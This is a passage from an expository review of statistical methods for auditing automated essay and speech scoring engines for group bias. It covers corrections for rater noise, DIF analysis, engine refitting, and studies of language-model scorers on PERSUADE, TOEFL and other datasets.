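The deliberately simple engine checked which pairs of adjacent characters appeared in an answer, such as the "tw" and "wo" in "two". Each pair had a weight, and the score was a constant plus the weights of all the pairs present. Johnson and McCaffrey chose the weights with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. They split the answers into ten parts and scored each part with weights fitted to the other nine, so the engine never scored an answer used to fit its weights. They left the scores unrounded.

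| Measure | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.911 | 0.907 | 0.876 |
| Correlation between engine and rater | 0.841 | 0.787 | 0.738 |
| QWK between engine and rater | 0.829 | 0.765 | 0.707 |
| PRMSE | 0.777 | 0.683 | 0.622 |

Johnson and McCaffrey admit that the engine does not perform very well on any of the questions. On question 3, it leaves 38 per cent of the variance in true scores unexplained. They cite a rule from PARCC, a US school testing programme, that an engine's correlation with raters should be less than 0.10 below the raters' correlation with each other. By that rule, the engine would pass on question 1 and fail on the other two. This weakness makes the engine useful to audit, because the unexplained variance leaves room for differences between groups.

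### Correcting for noise in the human scores

The obvious way to test for separation is to regress the machine score on the human score and the group:

M = a + b × H + group effect + error.

Like the conditional score difference, this regression can raise false alarms because H is a noisy measure of T. In the earlier example, the two groups' true means were one point apart and human scores had a reliability of 0.7 within each group. An engine that reproduced every true score seemed to favour the stronger group by 0.3 of a point.

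The noise had flattened the slope b from 1 to 0.7. In general,

false group effect = (1 − reliability) × (slope of M on T) × (difference in mean true scores).

The same mistake can make teachers look more biased than they are. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) examined why Dutch teachers recommend less academic secondary schools for poorer children than for richer children with the same test scores. Error in the test scores accounted for 35 to 43 per cent of the gap.

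Errors-in-variables regression removes the false effect by subtracting the rater-error variance before calculating the slope. The auditor estimates that variance from the answers that two raters scored. With two groups, the calculation is

b = Cov(M, H) / (Var(H) − rater-error variance),

group effect = (difference in mean M) − b × (difference in mean H),

where the covariance and variance are those within groups. If the human scores in the example have a variance of 1.0 within each group, 0.3 of it is rater error. Then b becomes 0.7 / (1.0 − 0.3) = 1, and the group effect is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, as it should be.

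Johnson and McCaffrey had seven racial and ethnic groups, so they used the matrix version:

coefficients = (D′D − nV)⁻¹ D′M.

D has one row for each of the n answers, containing a 1, the human score minus its mean, and indicators for six of the seven groups, with the seventh as the baseline. V is zero except for the human-score entry, which is the rater-error variance. Without nV, this would be the formula for ordinary regression. A Wald test then checks jointly whether all six group effects could be zero, allowing for their uncertainty.

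The raters in this audit agreed closely, so the correction is fairly small. If two groups' true means were half a point apart on question 1, ordinary regression would produce a false gap of about 0.035 of a point (0.78 × 0.09 × 0.5). That is small compared with the scale, but it is more than half the largest gap the audit found on that question.

### Testing slope and scatter

Errors-in-variables regression gives each group a single number, the average amount by which the engine raises or lowers its scores at a given true score. But an engine can violate separation in other ways, so Johnson and McCaffrey also used a structural equation model, which fits several linked equations at once. For group g, the equations are

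H = T + rater error,

M = c_g + b_g T + engine error, with variance v_g,

T = μ_g + individual variation.

Separation requires c, b and v to be the same in every group. If c differs, the engine adds a bonus or penalty to every answer from a group. If b is lower in one group, the engine gives that group less credit for each improvement in quality, which hurts the group's best writers most. If v is higher in one group, the engine scores that group more erratically.

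The test fits the model twice, first letting c, b and v vary between groups and then forcing them to be equal. If the forced version fits much worse, the engine fails the test. With seven groups, equality imposes 3 × 6 = 18 constraints. When separation holds and the scores are approximately normally distributed, the loss of fit follows a chi-squared distribution with 18 degrees of freedom. The size of the unfairness for a group is

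(b_g − b)μ_g + (c_g − c),

where b and c are averages over the groups, weighted by size. This is the difference between the group's average machine score and what it would be if the engine treated every group in the average way.

### What the tests found

In the table below, the cut-off is the value that a statistic would exceed only 5 per cent of the time by chance.

| Statistic | Cut-off | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
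|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit when groups may differ | 40.1 | 79.56 | 54.67 | 437.39 |
| Misfit when groups must be equal | 61.7 | 164.08 | 194.50 | 833.78 |
| Structural equation test (difference) | 28.9 | 84.52 | 139.83 | 396.40 |
| Errors-in-variables test | 12.6 | 17.46 | 9.88 | 212.49 |

The structural equation test rejects separation on all three questions. The errors-in-variables test rejects it on questions 1 and 3 but not on question 2, where the p-value is 0.13.

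Johnson and McCaffrey suggest that errors-in-variables regression may be less able to detect unfairness, but caution that the structural equation test depends on assumptions about the distribution of scores. Those assumptions are questionable here, since human scores on a three-point scale cannot be normally distributed. The tests may also disagree on question 2 because they measure different things. If the engine's scores were more erratic for one group but right on average, only the structural equation test could detect it. Johnson and McCaffrey report only the average effects, so their results don't rule this out.

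Another reason for caution is that the model fits worse than chance would explain, especially on question 3, even when it allows the engine to treat groups differently. This version still assumes that rater error is equally large in every group. If raters were less consistent on some groups' answers, a single correction would be too small for those groups and too large for others. Departures from normality could also explain the misfit. An auditor could investigate by comparing rater agreement across groups, although 810 double-scored answers would leave few for the smallest groups.

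With this many answers, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so the next table shows the errors-in-variables effects in points. A positive number means that the engine gives a group higher scores than the average student whose answer has the same true score.

| Group | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −0.006 | −0.022 | −0.116 |
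| Asian | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.108 |
| Black | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.084 |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | −0.018 | −0.009 | −0.095 |
| Hispanic | −0.002 | 0.005 | −0.060 |
| White | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.038 |
| Multiracial, non-Hispanic | 0.012 | −0.007 | 0.066 |

On question 1, the largest gap is between Asian students and Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, at 0.059 of a point, or 0.084 of a standard deviation of the machine scores. The chapter's text mistakenly gives the largest gap as 0.047, between Asian students and American Indian or Alaska Native students. The error doesn't change the conclusion, since both gaps are very small on a three-point scale. The largest gap on question 2 is also small, at 0.057 of a point, or 0.097 of a standard deviation, between Asian students and American Indian or Alaska Native students.

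On question 3, the engine would on average give an Asian student 0.224 of a point (0.322 of a standard deviation) more than an American Indian student whose answer was equally good by the raters' standard. Asian students also had an advantage of 0.203 over Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, 0.192 over Black students and 0.168 over Hispanic students.

The SMD could easily have failed to show this. If the engine behaves like a best linear prediction, and Asian students' true scores on question 3 averaged 0.29 of a point above the overall mean, the pull towards that mean would cancel their bonus of 0.108 and leave an SMD close to zero.

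Johnson and McCaffrey set no general limit for an acceptable effect, but recommend considering the stakes of the test, how much the question contributes to the total score, and whether a human rating counts alongside the engine's. A quarter of a point matters much less on one question among forty than on a single essay that decides a grade.

### Tracing the gap to words from the question

To find the source of the gap on question 3, Johnson and McCaffrey used a version of differential feature functioning. This method applies the idea of differential item functioning to the features an engine measures. A feature functions differently if, among answers with the same score, one group's answers contain more of it than another's.

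Earlier versions of the method compared answers with the same machine score or the same observed human score. Johnson and McCaffrey show why the machine score is a poor basis for comparison. Suppose an engine averages two equally noisy features, length and vocabulary. Among equally good answers, group A's are one unit higher on length, and the groups are equal on vocabulary. Among answers with the same machine score, something must offset group A's extra length, so group A will be half a unit lower on vocabulary, and an auditor may wrongly suspect the vocabulary feature. If both features favoured A by one unit, the comparison would show no difference.

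They avoided this problem by comparing answers with the same true score. For each letter pair, they reran the errors-in-variables regression, replacing the machine score with whether the pair was present. Then they multiplied each group effect by the pair's weight in the engine. For example, if a pair appeared in 60 per cent of one group's answers and 40 per cent of another's at the same true score, and had a weight of 0.05, it would contribute 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01 of a point, to the gap. Since the engine's score is a sum of weights, the contributions of all the pairs add up to the total gap.

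The five letter pairs that most favoured Asian students over American Indian or Alaska Native students were "pr", "ua", "id", "tw" and "mo". All except "pr" appear in the wording of the question, which asked students to identify "two distinct sides" and argue which was "more persuasive". Asian students were more likely to repeat these words, which raised the scores the engine gave them.

The number of different letter pairs in an answer also contributed to the gap. Answers by Asian students contained 127.4 different pairs on average, compared with 82.2 in answers by American Indian or Alaska Native students. Slightly more of the engine's weights were positive than negative, so using more pairs tended to raise the score, regardless of which pairs they were. Johnson and McCaffrey estimate that this added about 0.07 of a point to the gap, just under a third of it. Longer answers usually contain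 more different pairs, so the engine probably gave some credit for length.

Johnson and McCaffrey leave it to subject experts to decide whether repeating the question's words is construct-irrelevant. A difference in a feature is not always a sign of bias, because it may reflect a real skill that the overall score captures only partly. The words "more persuasive" could well be part of a good answer to this question, but the comparison holds the true score constant, so the raters have already given credit for whatever the words added to the answer's quality. If the human scores are sound, the extra points are an error by the engine.

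### Repairing the engine

If the engine is unfair on a question, a testing programme could drop the question or have people score it. But a test may have only a few written questions, and human scoring may cost too much. The developer could instead remove the features that cause the unfairness, one at a time, but this could make the engine less accurate or distort what it measures. Johnson and McCaffrey therefore propose two ways to refit the engine. Both use group membership only to choose the weights, so the refitted engine still needs no information about who wrote an answer to score it.

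In constrained fitting, the developer looks for the most accurate weights that make every estimated group effect exactly zero. If w is the list of weights and C is a table of the group effects for each feature, the task is to minimise

Σ (H − M)², subject to Cw = 0.

With seven groups, this imposes six constraints. The effects are zero only in the training answers, so the developer still has to check the engine on other answers. More groups add more constraints, which leave less freedom to predict the scores accurately.

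Penalised fitting allows some unfairness but makes it costly. For question 3, Johnson and McCaffrey minimised

½ Σ (H − M)² + h × (sum of absolute weights) + k × (sum of squared group effects).

The h term is the ordinary lasso penalty, and k sets how strongly unfairness is penalized. They measured group effects relative to the average over all students, but weighted every group's squared effect equally, so a small group counted as much as a large one.

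They tried nine values of k, from 1 to 100 million. Up to 10,000, the penalty made little difference, and an overall index of unfairness stayed near 0.11. The index then fell sharply and was close to zero at the highest values. Most of the improvement had happened by a k of one million, where PRMSE was 0.60, compared with 0.62 for the original engine.

Two percentage points of explained variance seems a small loss for such an improvement. The main problem is that the engine was too inaccurate to begin with. Johnson and McCaffrey conclude that it might be best not to use automated scoring for question 3, or to look for a better engine with different features.

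Johnson and McCaffrey also have reservations about repair in general. Refitting reweights features without regard to what they measure, so it may reduce the weight of something that belongs in the score. Removing differences between language groups may create differences between boys and girls. Refitting may also move some groups' mean machine scores further from their mean human scores to bring others closer, which Johnson and McCaffrey think some people could reasonably call unfair. Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, includes both constrained and penalised fitting in ETS's recommended practices. He repeats the warning about other groups and adds that making scores fair between groups may mean treating similar individuals differently.

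### Checking the raters

The tests and the repairs all assume that the human raters are fair. If the raters share a prejudice, the penalty for unfairness would push a fairer engine back towards that prejudice. Johnson and McCaffrey expect engines to reproduce the raters' biases more often than correct them, because engines learn from human scores.

One common check uses validity samples, answers that several experts have already scored and agreed on. The testing programme mixes them into each rater's ordinary work and compares the rater's scores with the experts'. Statistical models can also identify consistently harsh or lenient raters, whom the programme can then retrain or remove. Johnson and McCaffrey argue that a few biased raters do little damage as long as most are fair and the programme assigns answers at random, because their bias then looks like ordinary rater error. These safeguards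 work for individual lapses but not for a prejudice that the experts share.

### Using the method on other engines

The two tests need only machine scores, human scores and group labels, so an auditor can apply them to a neural network or a general language model. The diagnosis and repair are harder to transfer because they relied on the engine being a sum of weighted features. Johnson and McCaffrey left the extension to neural networks for future research. The audit demonstrates a method, but its results for a letter-pair engine from 2023 are little evidence of how fair current engines are.

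Later work has extended the statistics, but large audits have often used simpler checks. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) had already proposed another test that corrects for rater error, and the 2023 chapter does not settle which test works best. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) offers a version for small samples. By contrast, *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) proposes a framework that audits engines by comparing each group's accuracy and average error, without holding the true score constant.

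A lack of suitable data is part of the reason. In *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether their engines were fair to racial and ethnic groups. They used PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of American students' essays. Two raters had scored every essay, but the public file contains only one score for each, so they could not run a true-score evaluation.

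*On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) used the same collection and measured bias with the SMD. The original engine had SMDs between 0.146 and 0.178 in the five groups, all above the usual limit. But the SMD for all students together was 0.153, so most of the apparent bias was a tendency to overscore everyone. Publishing the second rater's scores would let researchers estimate rater error and look for group differences among students with the same true score.

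The direction of the bias can also differ between engines. The letter-pair engine favoured Asian students. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) used GPT-4o to score about 13,000 student essays, and GPT-4o's scores fell further below human scores for Asian American students than for other groups.

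## Comparing machine and human scores by group on real test responses

Most audits of real responses, unlike Johnson and McCaffrey's, don't correct for rater error. ETS researchers have long used this simpler design. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared human and machine scores by gender, ethnicity and country. Loukina and colleagues' results for a real speech engine show that a substantial group difference on a standard measure can be a misleading sign of unfairness. They report that many earlier studies took such a difference on any of the standard measures as a sign that the engine might be unfair.

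### A speech engine and six first languages

The engine used a scale from 1 to 4 to score the same 6,768 spoken answers that Loukina and colleagues had used to test their artificial engines. It predicted each score by regression from 77 measures of delivery, grammar and vocabulary, but it used no measures of content. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with the raters' scores.

The table shows, in points, how much higher or lower the engine scored each language group than the raters did, relative to the same difference for Spanish speakers. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant. The "expected" columns apply the earlier formulas to an engine that is equally accurate but blind to language group. They assume a rater reliability of 0.66 overall, or about 0.58 within a language group.

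| First language | Mean human score against Spanish speakers | Overall gap | Expected | Gap at the same human score | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | −0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – | −0.06 |
| Chinese | −0.32 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| German | 0.43 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | −0.63 | – | 0.15 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Korean | −0.29 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

Overall, the engine seems to score German speakers too low, but among answers with the same human score it seems to score them too high. Loukina and colleagues conclude that it gives German speakers higher scores than their proficiency warrants. However, an engine that ignored native language would produce almost the same two figures. Its scores would sit closer to the overall mean than human scores do, which lowers a strong group's average. Noise in the human scores would then make the engine seem to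 favour that group when the auditor compares answers with the same human score.

Japanese speakers are the exception. By either measure, their scores are about 0.13 to 0.15 of a point lower than a blind engine would give them. This is the best evidence in the data that the engine treats a language group differently.

Loukina and colleagues also built two alternative engines. The first left out 43 features that differed noticeably between language groups at the same human score. Its correlation with raters fell only to 0.67, and language's share of scoring error at a given human score fell from 6.2 to 3.0 per cent, but the share for the overall gap rose from 1.7 to 4.5 per cent. The second used a separate model for each language. The overall gap was no longer significant, but the share at a given human score rose to 13.5 per cent. If an auditor used only one of these measures, the choice of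 engine would therefore depend on which one it was.

### Why weaker groups can gain

The same pull towards the average can benefit a weak group when an engine only marks answers right or wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring* (Andersen, Mang and colleagues, 2025) studied German students' answers to reading questions in the 2015 round of PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The most accurate engine used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to convert each answer into numbers, which a standard classifier then used to mark it. The study found no discernible difference by gender, but students who mainly spoke a foreign language at home received slightly but significantly higher scores than their answers deserved.

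Andersen and colleagues explain that the engine was worse at recognising wrong answers than right ones, so groups with more wrong answers gained more. Suppose an engine accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 5 per cent of right ones, whoever wrote them. A group with 40 per cent wrong answers gains 5 percentage points (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5), and a group with 60 per cent wrong answers gains 10. The engine satisfies separation, but the weaker group still gains more. The gaps also differed between questions, depending on the engine's accuracy, the question's difficulty and how varied the students' wording was.

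### TOEFL essays by speakers of eleven languages

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* tests a current kind of engine on a much larger set of languages. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model, on 480 TOEFL essays. The model then scored 12,100 other essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of eleven languages. These essays answered eight questions that the model had not seen in training.

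The public file gives the human scores only in three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). The engine put 78 per cent of the essays in the same band as the raters, with a QWK of 0.70. Gayed then compared the engine's exact scores among essays in the same human band. The offset below is the average difference in engine score from other essays in the band, in standard deviations.

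| First language | Essays in the high human band | Offset of machine scores within bands | High-band essays that the engine also put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 | 86% |
| French | 42% | +0.32 | 79% |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 | 80% |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 | 75% |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 | 74% |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 | 71% |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 | 69% |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 | 57% |
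| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 | 59% |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 | 52% |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 | 58% |

This engine put nearly half of the high-band essays by Japanese speakers in a lower band, compared with one in seven of those by German speakers. It put 52 per cent of low-band essays by speakers of the four European languages in a higher band, but only 34 per cent of those by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers.

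The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the offsets. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of these essays (56 and 52) but had offsets in opposite directions. Chinese speakers wrote the most (83) and also had a negative offset.

Gayed leaves two explanations open. The engine may respond to features of writing that are associated with a writer's first language but not with quality, or the essays may differ in quality within the broad bands. A high-band essay could have earned a 4 or a 5, and a group with more strong writers will probably have more 5s in that band.

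The table gives some support to the second explanation. The offsets track the groups' general level, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the offset and the share of essays in the high band. But the size of the offsets is hard to explain this way. If scores in each region roughly follow a bell curve, the shares in each band imply that medium-band essays by speakers of the European languages should average about 0.1 of a point more than those by East Asian speakers, whereas the engine's gap was 0.33. Rater noise would widen the expected gap, but at least two raters scored each essay, which limits the noise. Real differences in quality therefore probably explain part of the offset, and some bias seems likely. The exact human scores would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the public collection doesn't include them.

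A different engine has also given German speakers high scores. Gayed cites a study in which Liu, Qi and Lu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection, written by speakers of four languages. The model scored all four groups higher than the raters did, and German speakers had the largest SMD, at +0.29. The high scores for German speakers are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but both results depend on the same essays and raters.

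### French certification essays

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* reports the most reassuring results. It covers the TCF, a test people take for purposes such as French naturalisation and immigration to Canada. The study trained eight engines based on CamemBERT, a French language model related to BERT, on 27,683 essays with two ratings each. It found no bias in the full collection, but some among essays on which the raters agreed poorly.

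The two raters differed by two levels of the six-level European scale on only 791 essays. Each engine was trained ten times, and each version was tested on a different tenth of the collection, which would give about 79 of these essays per test. Differences between tasks accounted for 10 to 13 per cent of the error in some engines, but only in one of the ten versions. Chance is a plausible explanation with so few essays, and so is noise in the human scores, since the reference score is least certain for these essays.

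The study also found no bias in the engines' scores on 961 essays that each had between 9 and 55 raters. Averaging so many ratings removes most of the noise, so this is better evidence than the result for the full collection. However, 961 essays is a small sample for a test whose candidates speak more than 200 languages, and a small group could still be at a disadvantage.

The way the main collection was built may also have helped the engines. Balancing the sample by level and language of use probably made the mix of strong and weak essays more similar between groups. Essays were also removed if the raters disagreed and neither rating matched the candidate's overall level. These steps were reasonable for training an engine, but they leave out some of the hardest cases for an audit.

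Some of the worst individual errors had no obvious link to a demographic group. One candidate wrote "è" instead of "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A French reader could follow the essay easily, but the engine scored it far too low. A comparison of group averages would not detect this kind of error unless the affected writers happened to share a group.

### School essays in the PERSUADE collection

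PERSUADE, the collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, records each writer's gender, race, economic status, disability status and English-learner status. Several teams have therefore audited scoring engines on these same essays and reached different conclusions.

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, fine-tuned the language model XLNet and tested it on 10,356 essays. It reached a QWK of 0.864, compared with 0.745 between two raters. Kwako and Ormerod weighted the essays so that the groups they compared had the same distribution of human scores, then measured the remaining gap in machine scores.

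The table gives both gaps in standard deviations. The last column estimates what a blind engine of similar accuracy would produce, assuming that the published score combines both ratings and has a reliability of about 0.85.

| Comparison | Gap in human scores | Gap in machine scores after matching | Expected from a blind engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls against boys | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Black against White | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
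| Hispanic against White | −0.29 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Asian against White | −0.04 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Economically disadvantaged against others | −0.58 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| English learners against others | −0.57 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Students with disabilities against others | −0.53 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Only the gaps for girls and for Black students were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Kwako and Ormerod conclude that the engine slightly magnified differences already present in the human scores. Rater noise could account for about half of each significant gap, and for most or all of the gaps for the three lowest-scoring groups. It cannot explain the advantage for Asian students, whose human scores were slightly below those of White students.

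The gaps are less than an eighth of a point on the six-point scale. Kwako and Ormerod point out that even small gaps affect many students in a large test and could determine whether some of them graduate.

*Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* reports SMDs that seem to show far larger bias on the same collection, but they are not usable as evidence of bias by the engine. They probably measure how far each group's scores are from the average, rather than how far machine scores are from human scores. Most of them are close to the plain difference between the group's human mean and the overall mean. The SMD is −0.59 for English learners, where that difference is −0.54, and −0.51 for students with disabilities, where it is −0.52. The SMD of +0.44 for Asian and Pacific Islander students fits neither reading well, because their human mean is only 0.04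 above average.

*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) compared nine engines on 20,626 PERSUADE essays using the three regression measures: overall score accuracy (OSA), overall score difference (OSD) and conditional score difference (CSD). Economic status produced a significant result more often than any other characteristic. For four of the engines, the table shows how many of the 12 essay questions had such a result.

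| Engine | OSA | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIPFLOW, a neural network that measures coherence | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| RankSVM, which learns to rank essays | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Support vector machine with general writing features | 0 | 1 | 0 |

BERT looks fair by the first two measures, and RankSVM by the third. The effects at a given human score were small in every engine, accounting for at most 2.8 per cent of the error.

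Yang and colleagues conclude that engines trained on the question they will score are often more biased by economic status than engines trained on other questions. That conclusion depends heavily on SKIPFLOW, one of the five question-specific engines. The other four have no significant OSA results, and they have significant OSD results on an average of 0.5 questions, compared with 2.25 for the engines trained on other questions. They still look worse on CSD, with an average of 2.5 questions against 1.25. The evidence does not show that either kind of training is fairer in general.

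### Differential item functioning: matching on other parts of the test

All these audits use the human score of an answer as the reference for that same answer. With differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, the auditor can instead match test-takers on their performance in other parts of the test, then check whether test-takers of equal proficiency from different groups get different scores on the question under study. Because the matching does not depend on scores for that question, the auditor can test human and machine scores separately.

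In one common version, the auditor sorts test-takers into levels of proficiency and calculates

DIF = Σ p × (F − R) / s.

DIF is the sum of p(F − R) across levels, divided by s, where F and R are the average scores of the group under study and the comparison group at each level, p is the share of the group under study at that level, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose 60 per cent of a group is at a low level, where it averages 0.2 of a point less than the comparison group, and 40 per cent is at a high level, where it averages 0.1 less. The weighted difference is −0.16, so with a standard deviation of 0.8, DIF is −0.20. ETS and other testing organisations use a convention that treats an absolute value below 0.17 as weak, 0.17 to 0.25 as moderate, and anything larger as strong, so the DIF in this example is moderate.

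Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, first applied DIF to one speaking question from ELPA21, a test of English for schoolchildren in several American states. Their statistical model estimates how difficult the question is for each group and how sharply it separates strong speakers from weak ones. A fine-tuned BERT model scored transcripts of 9,505 answers by children in grades 2 and 3. Neither the machine scores nor the human scores showed significant DIF by gender or home language. However, this was an easy audit to pass, because the typical answer lasted less than five seconds and 77 per cent of answers received full marks.

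*Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) was the larger follow-up. It covered 15,000 students in grades 2 to 3 and 9 to 12, ten first languages, and three speaking questions for each age group. The researchers matched students on listening, reading and writing, and compared speakers of nine languages with Spanish speakers.

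In grades 9 to 12, the average absolute difference in human scores was 0.196, which is moderate. BERT increased it by 0.025 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.011 to 0.039). The increase is statistically significant but very small, and no single language had a significant difference between its human and machine results. Averaging absolute values inflates both averages somewhat, because chance differences in small groups cannot cancel out.

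Most of the difference was therefore already in the human scores. In grades 9 to 12, speakers of nearly every other language did better than Spanish speakers of equal proficiency. In grades 2 and 3, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages did worse than Spanish speakers. In both age groups, differences by language were larger on the longest question than on the shortest, which may be why the earlier study of a very short question found none.

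An ordinary comparison of machine and human scores would have missed nearly all of this, because the engine's scores matched the raters' so closely. But DIF does not prove that the raters were biased. Students who read and write equally well may not speak equally well, perhaps because some have had more chances to talk in English. If so, both sets of scores reflected a real difference in speaking ability.

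### Shared bias and unknown causes

An engine that learns the raters' bias against a group can appear to favour that group. Suppose raters take 0.30 of a point off every answer from one group, and an engine trained on their scores learns to take off 0.25. The audit would find that the engine scores the group 0.05 higher than the raters do, which looks like a small advantage even though the group still loses 0.25 of a point on every answer.

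Kwako and Ormerod therefore claim only that their engine differs from the raters, and accept that it could be fairer than the raters. PERSUADE has no unbiased set of other questions to match students on, and Kwako and Ormerod wrote in 2024 that no public collection allowed this kind of differential item functioning (DIF) study.

The cause of a gap is equally hard to find. BERT scored the ELPA21 speaking responses from transcripts alone, yet the differences remained. Kwako and colleagues infer that accent cannot have affected the machine scores of students with identical transcripts. Accent could still have affected machine scores indirectly, if it influenced the raters whose scores trained BERT and students with different accents tended to use different words. Transcription errors seem an unlikely cause. In grades 9 to 12, the transcription software got 26 per cent of words wrong for Vietnamese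 speakers, compared with 16.5 per cent overall, yet their machine scores stayed close to their human scores.

Kwako and Ormerod tested whether the internal numbers that XLNet used to score an essay could also predict the writer's group. For most groups and questions, the predictions were weak. On one question about distance learning, the predictions identified English learners well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. But Kwako and Ormerod could not tell whether XLNet used that information in its scores. English learners also received lower human scores on average, so some of the same numbers could reflect the quality of the writing.

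## Experiments that change the answer's style or the student's stated identity

An experiment can directly test whether an engine uses information about a writer's group. Kwako and Ormerod could not tell this from XLNet's scores. The auditor takes a set of answers, changes one thing that should not affect the score, and has the engine score both versions. If nothing else differs between the versions, that change must have caused any difference in score.

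An auditor can change either the information that accompanies an answer, such as the student's name or race, or the answer itself, such as its spelling. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) does both to study feedback on essays. It presents the same 600 essays as the work of John, Emily or Alex, and in a separate test swaps gendered words within the essays.

### How a paired comparison works

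For each answer, the effect of the change is

effect = M(changed version) − M(original version).

Both versions of an answer have the same writer and topic, and the same true score if the change really is irrelevant. Differences in these factors might explain a gap between two groups of students, but they cannot explain a difference in machine scores between the two versions. The comparison needs no human scores, so rater error and prejudice cannot distort it. It would be hard to run with human raters, who might recognise an essay they had already read.

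Suppose an engine scores five invented answers on a scale of 1 to 10, first in formal English and then in an informal version with the same content.

| Answer | Formal | Informal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The average change is −0.8. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.45, so the standard error of the average is 0.45/√5, or 0.20, and the penalty is four times that. If five students had written the formal answers and five others the informal ones, the standard error would be 0.97, and a gap of 0.8 could easily be chance.

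Researchers usually report such a result as Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, but they don't all use the same standard deviation. The scores in the example have a standard deviation of 1.53 when the two versions are pooled, which gives d = −0.52. Dividing by the standard deviation of the changes gives −1.79. The first figure measures the penalty against the differences between students, and the second measures it against how much the penalty varies from answer to answer. A small penalty can therefore give a very large d by the second method if nearly every answer loses the same amount.

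An average can also hide effects on individual answers. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had language models score identical documents under different filenames. In one comparison, the average effect of an Asian name was zero because large shifts in the scores of individual documents cancelled out. With only four documents, this result is weak evidence about the effect of names, but it shows why audits should check individual shifts as well as averages.

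A language model's scores also vary between runs, which an auditor can measure by repeating the same prompt. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), which varied only the label describing a student, ran one of its models five times and found a test-retest reliability of 0.89. That was high enough to justify single runs in an experiment with 243,000 responses, but not to justify a conclusion from a single pair of responses.

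### Telling the engine who the student is

*Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, a poster at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), tested how demographic information affects AI assessment of writing by 652 students aged 13 to 16. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* gives a fuller account of the same experiment. The students had answered three questions about personal growth and social and emotional experiences as part of a mental health trial, and the researchers joined each student's answers into one text.

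The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored every text out of 100 under four conditions: the text alone, with demographic information, with a rubric, and with both. The trial had not recorded socioeconomic status or religion, so the researchers simulated them.

Demographic information raised scores by an average of 2.2 points compared with the text alone, and the rubric lowered them by 3.0. With both, scores were 0.5 points higher than with the text alone, which was not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that the two effects offset each other, but the rubric did not protect scores from the demographic information. Texts scored with both received about 3.5 points more than texts scored with the rubric alone, so the effect of demographics was at least as large with a rubric as without one.

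Without the rubric, the average gain was 2.16 points for mixed-race students, 2.16 for transgender and gender-diverse students, 1.75 for Hispanic students, 1.73 for White students and 1.65 for LGBQ+ students. The study found no significant change for Asian or Black students, for students of other races, or for male or nonbinary students.

The results only weakly support the researchers' suggestion that newer models may be overcorrecting by inflating the scores of marginalised students. White students gained about as much as Hispanic students, and the groups overlap heavily because 79 per cent of the sample was LGBQ+. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the groups differ, especially if one is much smaller. None of the four conditions added neutral information, so the models may have been responding to extra detail of any kind. Swapping one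 group label for another, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, would better test whether the models favour particular groups.

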